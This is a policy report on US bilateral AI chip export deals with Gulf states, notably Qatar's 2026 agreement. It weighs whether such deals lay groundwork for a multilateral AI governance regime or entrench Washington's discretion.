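# Bilateral AI Chip Deals and the Prospects for a Multilateral AI Regime

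## The chip deals and the multilateral alternative

Since 2025 the United States has granted access to advanced AI chips one country at a time. AI chips are the processors developers use to train and run large AI models. The processing capacity they supply is called compute, whether a customer owns the machines or rents time on them remotely. Exporters need the US government's permission to send these chips to much of the world. In a chip deal, the government authorises exports to a partner in return for security, investment or political commitments. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar have all made such deals.

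Each of the three negotiated separately with Washington, and no published term links any of them to the other two. In this hub-and-spoke pattern, one central state (the hub) has separate agreements with many partners (the spokes), which have no matching agreements with each other. A bilateral agreement is between two states, a plurilateral agreement is among a limited group of states, and a multilateral agreement is open in principle to all states under common rules.

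No multilateral agreement governs access to AI chips or the training of the largest models. People who want one disagree about whether the chip deals make it more or less likely. The deals may be producing security rules, inspection practices and a group of states used to both, which a multilateral agreement could build on. Or they may be leading Washington to prefer its own discretion, and its partners to prefer their private terms, until nobody with power wants common institutions.

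### Why chips can be bargained with

A few companies control the supply of AI chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips that AI developers use, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all the leading designs, using machines that only a few firms in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States can build. A buyer that Washington refuses therefore has no equally good supplier to turn to. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, by researchers who visited the country in late 2024, attributes American bargaining power to a package of chips, models and cloud services that China could not then match at scale. That power also depends on allies. Japan and the Netherlands restrict their own sales of chip-making machines to China, and the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warned that they might stop cooperating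 if Washington cut them off from chips as well.

American export controls also apply to trade outside the United States. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president power to regulate exports, chiefly through the Commerce Department, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces most of the controls. Under that law, Commerce can require a licence for an export from the United States, a re-export from one foreign country to another, or a transfer within a foreign country, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit office. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. A chip shipped from Taiwan to Doha can therefore need American permission even if it never enters the United States. BIS rewrote its chip controls in November 2026 but kept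 the rule's worldwide reach for advanced computing, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

An export licence is government permission for a particular export. The exporter tells the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) what it wants to ship, to whom and for what use. BIS assesses the application under a review policy, which may be a presumption of denial for a hostile destination and case-by-case judgement for others. It can then refuse the export or approve it, with or without conditions, and it can later suspend or revoke an approval. BIS can also change the review policy, as it did in January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

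A licence is useful in a negotiation because of its conditions, and G42, the UAE's state-linked AI company, faced such conditions before any of the present deals existed. According to CSIS, American pressure in 2023 and 2024 led G42 to sell its holdings in Chinese technology firms and remove equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, from its data centres. A G42 representative valued the scrapped Chinese hardware at $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though another conceded that much of it had already lost its value. Washington then reportedly licensed Nvidia chips for a Microsoft-operated site in the UAE. The extent of the change is less certain, because the Chinese shareholdings reportedly moved to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment firm under the same national security adviser who chairs G42. Licence conditions are less effective at controlling ownership elsewhere in the partner's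 economy than at removing equipment from a building.

Chips also differ from most controlled goods because customers can use them from anywhere. A data centre in the Gulf can rent compute to a customer in China without any chip leaving the building. The chip deals therefore set conditions on customers as well as on data centres, and in November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security addressed the same concern in a general regulation. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to have a licence to supply any data centre, wherever it is, that they know will provide large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another state under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard model of 2023.

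### From a general rule to separate deals

The United States began restricting AI chip exports to China in October 2022. In 2023 it extended licensing requirements to parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, partly because it feared that chips sent there would end up in China. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to replace these piecemeal controls with a worldwide system, the AI Diffusion Rule.

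The rule sorted countries into three groups. A small ring of close allies faced almost no restrictions. States under American arms embargoes, China and Russia among them, remained shut out. Everyone else fell into a large middle group, for which, as the Carnegie Endowment analysts describe it, the limits worked in layers:

- A company could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.
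- Each country could receive up to 50,000 H100-equivalents between 2025 and 2027, and twice that if it signed a government-to-government agreement with the United States.
- Data-centre operators could go beyond these caps if they met strict security and reporting standards. The large American cloud companies that qualified could place no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country, and no more than 25 percent of their AI chips in the whole group.

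The rule also controlled the export of model weights, the learned parameters that make up a trained AI system, for the most advanced models.

Under this scheme, a government could already use a bilateral agreement to double its quota, the size of which was published in the Federal Register. Allies still complained. The rule placed India, Israel and Poland in the middle group and stated no way to leave it.

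Commerce never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying, it announced in a press release that it would not enforce it, but the text remained in the regulations until BIS rescinded most of it in November 2026. On 15 May 2025, President Trump unveiled the first of the new deals in Abu Dhabi with the president of the UAE.

The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership" that includes a five-gigawatt data-centre campus, the largest outside the United States, which G42 would build and operate with American companies. The two governments reserved the campus's compute for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers, and promised to strengthen "Know-Your-Customer" checks, which suppliers use to verify their customers' identities.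 Under a preliminary understanding, the UAE would receive 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, according to *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment* by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf. In the same week, Nvidia agreed to sell 18,000 chips to Saudi Arabia, whose sovereign wealth fund had just set up an AI company called Humain.

Very little happened for months afterwards. BIS reportedly issued the first licences under the Emirati deal in early October 2025, and those were for American customers in the UAE, not for G42. The Carnegie analysts had predicted such trouble a week before the Abu Dhabi ceremony. They wrote that a government that replaced its general framework with individually negotiated deals would face dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions without the staff to handle them.

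While the Gulf states waited, the White House signed "Technology Prosperity Deals" with three allies: Britain on 18 September 2025, and Japan and South Korea in October. The agreements grant no chips, and none of the three countries needed a quota because all had been in the Diffusion Rule's top tier. The British agreement, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. In it, the two governments agree to promote each other's AI exports and to have their AI institutes work together on measurement and standards for AI models. The memorandum is not legally binding, and either government can end it by written notice. If they cannot agree on an end date, it ends after 180 days.

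The Japanese and Korean versions provide for coordinated AI exports, tighter protection of technology and the same work between AI institutes, according to the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025). McKenzie (2025) reported in *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* that they too lack legal force. The hub-and-spoke pattern appears here among close allies, three of which agreed to do nearly the same work on AI standards, each in a separate document with Washington.

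The US Commerce Department issued the first large approvals for Gulf companies on 19 November 2025, authorising G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, from its then newest generation, Blackwell. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not specify. The quantity was small compared with the promises of May. In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, Soliman (2026), an analyst at the Middle East Institute, estimates that one gigawatt of data-centre capacity takes about 500,000 chips, so each company could buy enough for about seven percent of a gigawatt. Soliman thought the precedent mattered more than the number, because the US government now had a mechanism it could use again at larger scale.

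In May 2026, a year after the ceremony, the UAE's ambassador in Washington confirmed that a first batch of chips had arrived, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. In July, the US loosened its export controls on the country, Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*.

### The Qatar deal

The newest chip deal also has the fullest public terms. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Partnership" with Qatar. The name reflects an executive order under which official American documents now use "SI" instead of "AI". Commerce agreed to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 may go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The deal sets requirements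 for physical access to the chips, remote access to their compute and customer identity, and BIS will monitor compliance.

The split gives American companies two-thirds of the chips. American courts and regulators can reach these companies' head offices, whereas Washington's main leverage over QAI is the threat to stop supplying it. Even so, QAI's share is large. The Diffusion Rule would have put Qatar in the middle group, which could receive at most 100,000 H100-equivalents per country through 2027 even after signing an agreement, not counting chips for operators that qualified for special status. QAI alone may receive 100,000 chips, though it has a year longer to buy them, and Blackwell chips have more than twice the processing performance of the H100. Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) compares the Qatari total with the 35,000 chips each for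 Saudi Arabia and the UAE a year earlier. The same report covers a plan by Nvidia's partners to install more than 200,000 chips in Israel by 2030, but that is a commercial project, not a chip deal in the sense used here.

Much of the legal detail of the Qatari deal is not public. Commerce published a summary of a few paragraphs, but not the agreement itself. It counted "advanced chips" without naming a model or a unit of performance, so the total compute is unknown and could double from one chip generation to the next. Commerce gave no standard for access controls or customer checks, and did not say how often operators must report, whether American officials may inspect the sites, or what happens after a breach. It is also unclear whether each shipment will still need its own licence. Commerce noted that the deal followed a May 2025 economic partnership, which it valued at $1.2 trillion or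 more, but did not say whether the chips depend on Qatar's commitments under that partnership.

Commerce described the security requirements as similar to those in its earlier deals in the region. If that is accurate, BIS may already have a regional standard, but nobody outside the governments and companies concerned can check, and a fourth state preparing for a deal could not look it up. Soliman, who supports the Gulf deals, had asked for the requirements on G42 and Humain to be made public so that investors could plan and all trusted partners would follow the same protocols.

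The Gulf deals are less public than the agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea, even though they have larger practical effects. The British memorandum is published in full and is not binding. The Gulf deals move hardware worth tens of billions of dollars, but the terms governing its use are secret.

### What would count as a multilateral regime

Scholars of international relations use "regime" to mean the principles, rules and procedures around which states' expectations converge in a given field. In this report, a multilateral AI regime has four features.

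*Common rules* means that all members work under the same text and can read it. The text may treat classes of states differently if it spells out those classes, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does for states with and without nuclear weapons. *Open membership* means that any state that accepts the obligations can join without needing one particular member's favour. *Shared monitoring* means that a body answerable to the members gathers and checks the information. One such body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, whose inspectors verify that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *Limits on the strongest member's discretion* means that a procedure, a vote or a tribunal prevents that member from rewriting the terms or withholding the benefits at will.

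| Feature | Multilateral regime | Chip deal (Qatar) |
|---|---|---|
| Common rules | One public text for all members | Terms negotiated with one partner; quantities public, security requirements not |
| Open membership | Any state that accepts the obligations can join | Washington chooses the partner and the moment |
| Shared monitoring | A common body inspects and reports to the members | BIS monitors; no published role for other states |
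| Limits on the strongest member | Procedures restrain it | No published limit on Washington's power to change or stop exports |

Few real institutions have all four features. The United Nations Security Council is considered multilateral even though five states hold a veto. An arrangement can also have one feature without the others, as the Diffusion Rule had public, common rules but none of the other three. The US government alone wrote the rule, sorted the countries and would have enforced it, and it dropped the rule with a press release. A future American government could publish one standard for all its chip deals, which would meet the first criterion in the table without changing the others.

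The last line is probably the hardest to change, because the United States would give up significant powers by accepting a common procedure. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a regulation imposing new licence requirements on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk that chips would leak from there to China. The Commerce Secretary can add further countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. For states that tolerate evasion, BIS lists possible consequences that include import restrictions and "downgrading the country's status in the U.S. export control regime".

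### Where the positions part

Few people in this debate dispute the table, but they disagree about whether what the right-hand column describes can develop into what the middle column describes. That disagreement involves several narrower disputes.

The deals require operators in the Gulf to control access to their data centres, identify their customers and report to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Optimists see these practices as the core of a future inspection system, tested in several countries before anyone drafts a treaty. Sceptics reply that the reports go only to Washington, and that practices designed to keep American chips away from China may be of little use for checking what anyone, including Americans, does with compute.

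Bargaining country by country is slow and ties up scarce American officials, as the months of waiting in 2025 showed. With thirty such deals to manage, Washington might come to want a standard contract and eventually a common institution to run it. But separate deals also let it ask each country for something different, such as investment, a break with Huawei or help in a regional conflict, and a common rule would end that.

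It is equally unclear whether the partner states would favour general rules. A state that has accepted strict conditions may support such rules so that its rivals must accept the same conditions, or it may prefer to keep an advantage that its neighbours lack. Qatar's 300,000 chips are worth more to Qatar if few others in the region can get as many. The United States has also gathered some of its partners in Pax Silica, a group formed in December 2025 to cooperate on AI and semiconductor supply chains. The same dispute extends to whether such groups broaden cooperation to more states or merely organise those that already have bilateral ties with the United States.

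People also disagree about whether the deals will last long enough for a multilateral regime to build on them, which would take some years. The deals rest on executive authority, and the Diffusion Rule lasted four months before a new administration set it aside. China is also not a party to any of them. Those who think an AI agreement is worth little without China tend to look for the decisive step outside the Gulf, and to judge the chip deals mainly by whether they make that step harder.

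The two sides often compare the deals with different alternatives without noticing, which underlies their disagreement. A secret bilateral contract looks like a retreat compared with a working treaty, but like the beginning of control compared with unconditional sales, or with no sales and a Gulf full of Chinese hardware.

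## The case that bilateral deals prepare a wider agreement

Pablo Chavez, formerly head of global public policy at Google Cloud, has made the fullest case for building a wider agreement from the chip deals. His report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *U.S. AI Statecraft* (2025), treats American projects in the UAE and Saudi Arabia as possible "prototypes" for later partnerships. A state that wants American chips has to accept conditions on who runs the data centre, who may use it and who may inspect it. Governments that would be unlikely to accept such rules in the abstract may accept them to get the chips.

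Chavez does not think the deals can prepare a wider agreement as they stand. Of the four projects in the report, only Microsoft's 2024 partnership with G42 had a detailed security agreement. It requires G42 to screen out Chinese customers, sets up a joint compliance committee that is meant to meet every quarter, and lets Microsoft seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. Oversight was weakest for Humain's purchase from Nvidia, which had no known equivalent agreement in October 2025, even though Humain was expected to own and run the whole installation and so have more control than the partners in the other projects.

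Chavez proposes a remedy with three levels. Washington would sign government-to-government agreements based on one standard text, with country-specific additions. It would consider requiring large or risky data centres to join its Validated End-User programme, under which BIS approves a site in advance and gains audit and inspection rights in return. Companies would then write the conditions into their contracts. Public criteria would determine which countries qualify, and an "AI Cooperation Forum" would connect the partners with each other. Most of this would remain American policy, which Washington could change, but Chavez also suggests letting close allies help define and enforce the security standards.

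Egan (2025) goes further towards multilateral rules in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Egan wants the United States and its closest allies to keep the most powerful computing clusters while American companies supply lesser amounts of compute to everyone else. The United States would begin with customised bilateral agreements, but the strategy "must ultimately scale from the bilateral and regional stages to the multilateral stage". At that last stage, the United States would use bodies such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization to propose common security standards for data centres.

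Egan argues that a dominant state should take this trouble to gain legitimacy. In the 2010s, a UN Security Council resolution on Iran helped Washington impose sanctions even on banks in third countries. Without the resolution, those sanctions would have met much more resistance. Egan also argues that global standards should eventually include China, because an accident with unsafe AI abroad could harm Americans.

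Neither author explains in detail how a set of contracts would turn into common rules. Their work and that of writers who propose AI treaties suggest four ways this could happen, each depending on a different assumption.

### Repeated clauses become a template

BIS writes security terms for one partner. When the next state applies, officials reuse the text, because new drafting takes time and the applicant can hardly object to terms its neighbour has accepted. After several deals, governments and companies treat those clauses as the normal conditions for buying chips. Negotiators of a plurilateral agreement can then adopt a text that most members already follow.

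There are some signs that terms are repeated from one deal to the next. In 2025 Chavez listed nearly identical licence conditions that observers expected for the UAE and Saudi Arabia: a ban on Chinese technology and personnel, logging of activity, auditable records and American inspection rights. The Commerce Department sees Qatar's terms as similar to the earlier ones. The allocation of chips is also similar, since the preliminary Emirati plan reserved a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies in the country, and Qatar's national company gets a third. Soliman, writing for the Middle East Institute, expects a "plug-and-play" framework to spread from the first approvals to the other Gulf states, East Africa and South Asia.

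Companies may also press for a wider agreement. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that chip manufacturers would prefer one multilateral standard to several sets of compliance rules, and compares this with the pressure that led nearly 200 states to adopt common standards for civil aviation. A cloud company with sites in Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha would have a similar interest in building all three to one specification.

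This argument assumes that Washington wants roughly the same things from each partner. Egan recommends "bespoke" agreements for India and Brazil because their ambitions and their ties to China differ from those of the Gulf states, and each adjustment makes it harder to draw a common text from the deals. Although BIS can copy a secret contract from its own files, a conference of thirty governments cannot, so the clauses also have to become public at some point.

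### Compliance work trains inspectors

The deals oblige operators to keep records and check customers, so BIS hires and trains people to read the records and visit the sites. Operators and regulators in the partner state learn what an inspector will ask for. Over several years, both sides find out which checks catch diversion and which only add paperwork. An international agency could later recruit these people and adopt their methods, as the IAEA inherited work that American nuclear inspectors had begun.

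Chavez gives an example of a change that inspectors could detect only by following a site over time. A Gulf operator starts with 100,000 licensed chips, then adds a few thousand more, extra cooling and another building. Each addition seems to comply with the rules, yet the site ends up far larger than the one American officials reviewed. Chavez calls this "drift" and finds that no American agency was responsible for monitoring exported AI systems across all foreign sites. The report recommends more technical staff at BIS and AI officers in key embassies, who would monitor compliance locally.

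The proposed treaties would need much of the same information. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, has designed an agreement on chip exports that would begin with a registry of advanced chips and their owners. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield estimates that a minimal registry would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The agreement would then add random audits of suppliers, followed by security features on the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also proposes tracking chips, to enforce a limit on the total computation used to train a model.

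The assumption here, which may be only partly true, is that skill in finding missing chips carries over to checking what people do with the chips that are present. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the leading treaty proposals, including Belfield's, rely on tools that are not yet good enough, such as meters on the chip and cryptographic proof that a training run obeyed the rules. An inspector in Doha could become very good at counting processors without learning how to recognise a forbidden training run. Inspections also require staff, and Egan reported in 2025 that the licensing workload at BIS had doubled in a decade while its employees still used computer systems from the early 2000s.

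### Partners with something to lose form a coalition

A state that has spent billions on data centres full of American chips, and has given up Chinese suppliers to get them, has reason to object if a rival receives the same chips on easier terms. Several such states, meeting regularly in the same forum, could press for equal terms and sponsor a general agreement.

Belfield makes a related argument about safety. Countries that regulate their own AI developers will not want another country to attract business as a "compute haven", like a tax haven, and will have reason to deny it chips. Belfield adds that advanced chips are hard to stockpile, because new generations make old ones uncompetitive within a few years. Coalition members would therefore keep needing new chips and stay interested in maintaining the arrangement that supplies them.

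Pax Silica offers a possible forum for a wider agreement. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States, India and eight other members signed a declaration that treats the protection of AI supply chains as a shared endeavour. The signatories planned five working groups but imposed no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Pax Silica gives officials from the partner states a place to meet, which the chip deals alone do not, but so far few obligations to each other.

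A coalition can form only if partners value equal treatment more than a private advantage and continue to need American chips. Egan thought in 2025 that the Gulf states were unlikely to turn to China soon, because Chinese chipmakers could not meet demand at home. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* gives a less confident view of the longer run, because the deals will take years to carry out and either side could reconsider its commitments.

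### Outsiders seek entry and accept the conditions

States without a deal see investment in data centres go to neighbours that have one, so they ask the United States for the same access, and it sets the same conditions. Each new deal leaves the remaining states further behind, until most states follow the rules and a treaty only formalises them. Economists have modelled similar rushes into trade agreements.

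Advocates of an AI treaty rely heavily on this incentive. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) takes the idea from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered the benefits of nuclear technology alongside limits on its dangers. As *Sharing the AI Windfall* summarises O'Keefe's proposal, a coalition probably led by the United States would regulate AI at home, prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities and share enough of the benefits to make membership worth the burden.

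Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would turn the incentive into an export rule. Members would refuse to sell large quantities of advanced chips to any state that an International AI Agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. The proposal is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports in a similar way. Only the main producers (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) would have to participate actively at first, and other states would join to keep their supply. The website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that calls for a halt to superintelligence, has a draft treaty with a similar rule. The treaty's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* lets members sell chips only to each other and describes access to them as a "positive incentive to join".

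States have been joining Pax Silica. Israel and Qatar joined within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). In June, *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (IANS, 2026) reported that Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands had signed up, bringing the number of supporters to more than 20. Qatar joined ten months before it got its chip deal, as one would expect if membership helps states get such deals. But Qatar's economic partnership with Washington predated both, so the effect of accepting common principles cannot be separated from the effect of money in its case.

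The prospect of access to chips produces common rules only if countries must follow those rules to get it. If Washington also grants access in exchange for investment or diplomatic favours, outsiders will learn to offer those instead. They must also believe that they will receive what they were promised. *Sharing the AI Windfall* recommends that the United States make modest promises early and keep them, so that other governments have reason to trust it in larger negotiations.

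### Partial order now or a treaty later

All four mechanisms rest on an argument about feasibility. A universal treaty would need both China and the United States, and Belfield sees three obstacles to bringing China into an international AI agency: general hostility between the two powers, Chinese anger at the chip controls, and American and allied fears of espionage. An agency made up of American allies is more likely. Both American parties support the export controls. On this view, the controls will continue with or without a treaty, so governments can choose only whether to attach something better to them.

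Each of Belfield's steps is also useful on its own. A chip registry helps catch smugglers even if no treaty follows, and governments can build one without committing to an international agency. Chavez likewise argues that Washington should start with basic safeguards and refine them later, because if it waits for a perfect framework, buyers may turn to Chinese suppliers that ask fewer questions.

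This is a strong argument for starting with a small group, but it supports the present chip deals less directly. Belfield wrote in September 2024, before the Gulf deals of 2025, and mentions the UAE and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might resent the proposed agreement. That agreement would make access to chips conditional on how a state regulates AI development. The published terms of the Qatari deal concern access to the chips and the identity of customers, and a country could meet them without regulating AI models. Partial order is also better than none only if it leaves fuller order possible. A shared registry fairly clearly does, but a state with a privileged supply of chips might later defend that privilege.

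### Treaty or American leadership

Advocates of building on the deals do not all want the same result. Egan and Chavez mainly want to keep the United States ahead of China. Egan hopes that Washington can "write the rulebook that others will follow", and Soliman wants Gulf data centres to help the United States "outscale" China. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, stated the aim most plainly in July 2025, as quoted by CSET: "We want the entire world to be running on an American artificial intelligence stack". This group welcomes shared rules because they make American technology safer to export and easier for others to accept.

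In Belfield's work and the treaty drafts, chips are a means of creating an institution. Other writers begin from the needs of countries without advanced AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that sharing AI resources could bring these countries into a safety treaty, and Oxford's *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* combines technology transfer with limits on dangerous capabilities to distribute the gains more fairly.

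*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing, which gives another state money, technology or monitored access without much changing the balance of power, from power-sharing, which gives it capabilities or decision rights that do change the balance. The leadership papers mostly propose benefit-sharing, apart from Chavez's suggestion about close allies. A multilateral regime that limits its strongest member requires power-sharing, and *Sharing the AI Windfall* doubts that anything less would persuade China to give up its most advanced AI development. The two groups can therefore support the same chip deals for years and disagree only when a common rule would first stop Washington from doing something it wants to do.

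### What should happen if this view is right

If the deals are preparing a wider agreement, the following should become visible over the next few years:

- Later deals reuse the security terms of earlier ones and take less time to negotiate, and Washington eventually publishes a standard text.
- BIS and American embassies add monitoring staff, regulators in partner states carry out some of the checks, and at least some findings go to a body other than the US government.
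- States that already have chips call for common conditions, even where these would cost them an advantage over their neighbours.
- Outsiders tighten their rules on customers and re-exports before Washington offers them anything, and those that meet the conditions get chips without large investment pledges.
- A new American administration keeps the main terms.

An increase in the number of deals, or in the chips shipped under them, would not help settle whether bilateral deals prepare a wider agreement, because both numbers would also rise if Washington were just finding its own discretion increasingly useful.

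## The case that bilateral deals entrench American discretion

Critics of the chip deals expect them to make a wider agreement harder to reach, because each deal lets Washington cut off the partner's chip supply and gives the partner a reason to court Washington instead of joining other partners in asking for common rules. If they are right, the deals could multiply for years without bringing a common institution any closer.

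### Keeping weaker states apart

The argument predates AI chips. In *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), the legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti and the political scientist George Downs argued that powerful states had partly intended international law to become a patchwork of narrow treaties and overlapping bodies, because it gives them an order that "they alone can alter". Many lawyers thought the patchwork was harmless or even healthy.

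Their explanation depends on vote-trading. Weaker states are numerous and want different things, so they seldom agree on any single issue. Small groups in a national parliament get round this problem by supporting each other's bills, but they can do so only because the same parliament decides many issues. According to Benvenisti and Downs, powerful states use four strategies that keep such a place from forming among states:

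- They sign many narrow agreements instead of a few broad ones.
- They negotiate at one-off or infrequent conferences.
- They give treaty bodies as little independent authority as possible.
- They threaten to leave a body that listens too much to weaker states, or move its business elsewhere.

The 2007 article mostly concerns treaties with many members. In a later working paper, *International Law in the Age of Bilateralism*, Benvenisti extends the argument to hub-and-spoke networks, using a game devised by the political scientist Barry Weingast. A ruler needs the support of at least one of two citizens. The ruler moves first and may violate the rights of either or both. The citizens can defeat the violation only if both resist, and each loses something by resisting. They fail to cooperate if they play once, but may resist together if they expect to play many times, provided each gains more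 from doing so than from siding with the ruler. Weingast thought this so difficult that the most likely result is an alliance between the ruler and one citizen at the other's expense.

Suppose Washington asked Saudi Arabia and Qatar for an investment pledge that neither wanted to make. If both refused, Washington might have to relent, since it wants the Gulf to use American technology. If only one refused, the other would get the chips. Separate talks on separate timetables make a joint refusal harder. They also leave the United States as the only party that can trade across issues. It can combine chips, investment and the removal of Huawei equipment in one bargain, while its partners have no forum for similar bargains with each other.

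Benvenisti does not think this is unique to President Trump. The Obama administration negotiated separately with the European Union and with eleven Pacific states, and China has linked more than sixty countries to itself through the bilateral treaties, contracts and memoranda of its Belt and Road Initiative. In his account, a dominant state supports multilateral bodies while it controls them, because other members then share the costs. It turns to bilateral deals once weaker members learn to act together, as they did in the UN General Assembly in the 1970s. The theory is hard to refute because it explains both support for institutions and withdrawal from them as self-interest. But it does identify a gap in the chip deals, which give the partners no regular occasion to bargain as a group.

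### Watching and cutting off

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain that the hub gets its power because companies looking for efficiency build networks in which most traffic passes through a few central points. SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange payments, grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Each new member made SWIFT more useful to the others and harder to leave.

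A state with jurisdiction over such a hub can gain two powers, but only if it also has laws and agencies capable of exploiting its position. The *panopticon effect* is the ability to gather information from what passes through the hub. The *chokepoint effect* is the ability to restrict or punish other parties' use of it.

Cloud services fit this description closely. Three American companies hold well over 60 percent of the world market, according to *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026). A cloud company knows who its customers are and how much compute they rent, and can close an account at once. Washington can therefore monitor foreign users and cut them off through companies under its jurisdiction. This monitoring is limited because American companies often see little of what customers do with the chips, as *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (Phillips-Robins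 and Winter-Levy, 2025) points out.

When a foreign company owns the chips, however, Washington learns about them only if the deal requires reports or inspections, and refusing the next licence does not switch off the chips already installed. Farrell and Newman treat reliance on a foreign supplier that has no substitute as a separate and older kind of power, which they call bilateral dependence. In Qatar, Washington would have both network powers at the sites that American companies operate, but mainly bilateral dependence at QAI's sites.

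Farrell and Newman expect hubs to become entrenched in the short to medium term, because a challenger has to persuade many users to move at the same time, but they make no such prediction for the long term. When several states control the hubs, they must cooperate to use them, as the United States must with the allies that hold parts of the chip supply chain.

### Deal-making in place of strategy

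In *A Strategy of Extraction*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Bauerle Danzman (2026) argues that American deal-making has displaced technology strategy. In August 2025, the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of some AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December it approved sales of a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, for 25 percent. The Biden administration's rules had been cumbersome, but companies and allies could read them and plan accordingly.

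Bauerle Danzman argues that the change reflects more than haste, because an administration that wants to bargain freely benefits from weakening the agencies that write and enforce regulations. A president cannot easily trade away a security commitment once it has become a formal regulation. The essay cites the removal in January 2026 of the head of the BIS office responsible for keeping Chinese technology out of connected vehicles. The rule restricting that technology remains in force, but BIS has lost much of its capacity to enforce it.

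The essay also draws on the political scientists Alexander Cooley and Daniel Nexon, who argue that the purpose of the administration's deals is private gain for insiders. It gives the example of MGX, an Emirati investment firm that bought $2 billion of stablecoin from World Liberty Financial at about the time Steve Witkoff, the president's envoy, was negotiating chip access for the UAE. World Liberty's co-founders include Trump and Witkoff. The timing does not prove that the purchase was made in return for chip access. The argument that the deals entrench American discretion does not depend on such a trade, because a president who bargained only for the national interest would also find it useful to keep chip access free of fixed rules.

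The spread of the Gulf model to allies matters more for a multilateral regime. South Korea had almost unrestricted access to American AI chips under the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Bauerle Danzman, it now faces conditions that include investing in American data centres, and Commerce officials have cited the Gulf deals as the template. Terms are spreading from one deal to another, as optimists hope, but the term being copied is a payment to the United States, which would have little place in a treaty among equals.

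The claim that deals have replaced rules needs some qualification. BIS issued detailed general regulations on chips in November 2026, five months after the essay appeared, so it can still write such rules. But the Commerce Secretary can extend those regulations to more countries, which gives Washington new occasions to bargain.

### Dependence seen from the partners' side

Some of the criticism comes from the Gulf itself. In an essay published by the Abu Dhabi research centre TRENDS, Ereli describes "compute-bundled diplomacy", in which a government obtains chips and security guarantees partly in exchange for political alignment. A state that ties itself to one supplier solves its immediate shortage but weakens its ability to develop compute in other ways. Its future access then depends on American foreign policy, which may change.

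The partners did agree to these terms. Benvenisti and Downs (2014), in *Comment on Nico Krisch, The Decay of Consent*, cite the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who likened most states' consent to international rules to a computer user's consent to an operating-system upgrade. The user may refuse, but then has to manage without the upgrade. Gulf governments had more choice than such a user, since they could offer capital and energy that American companies wanted.

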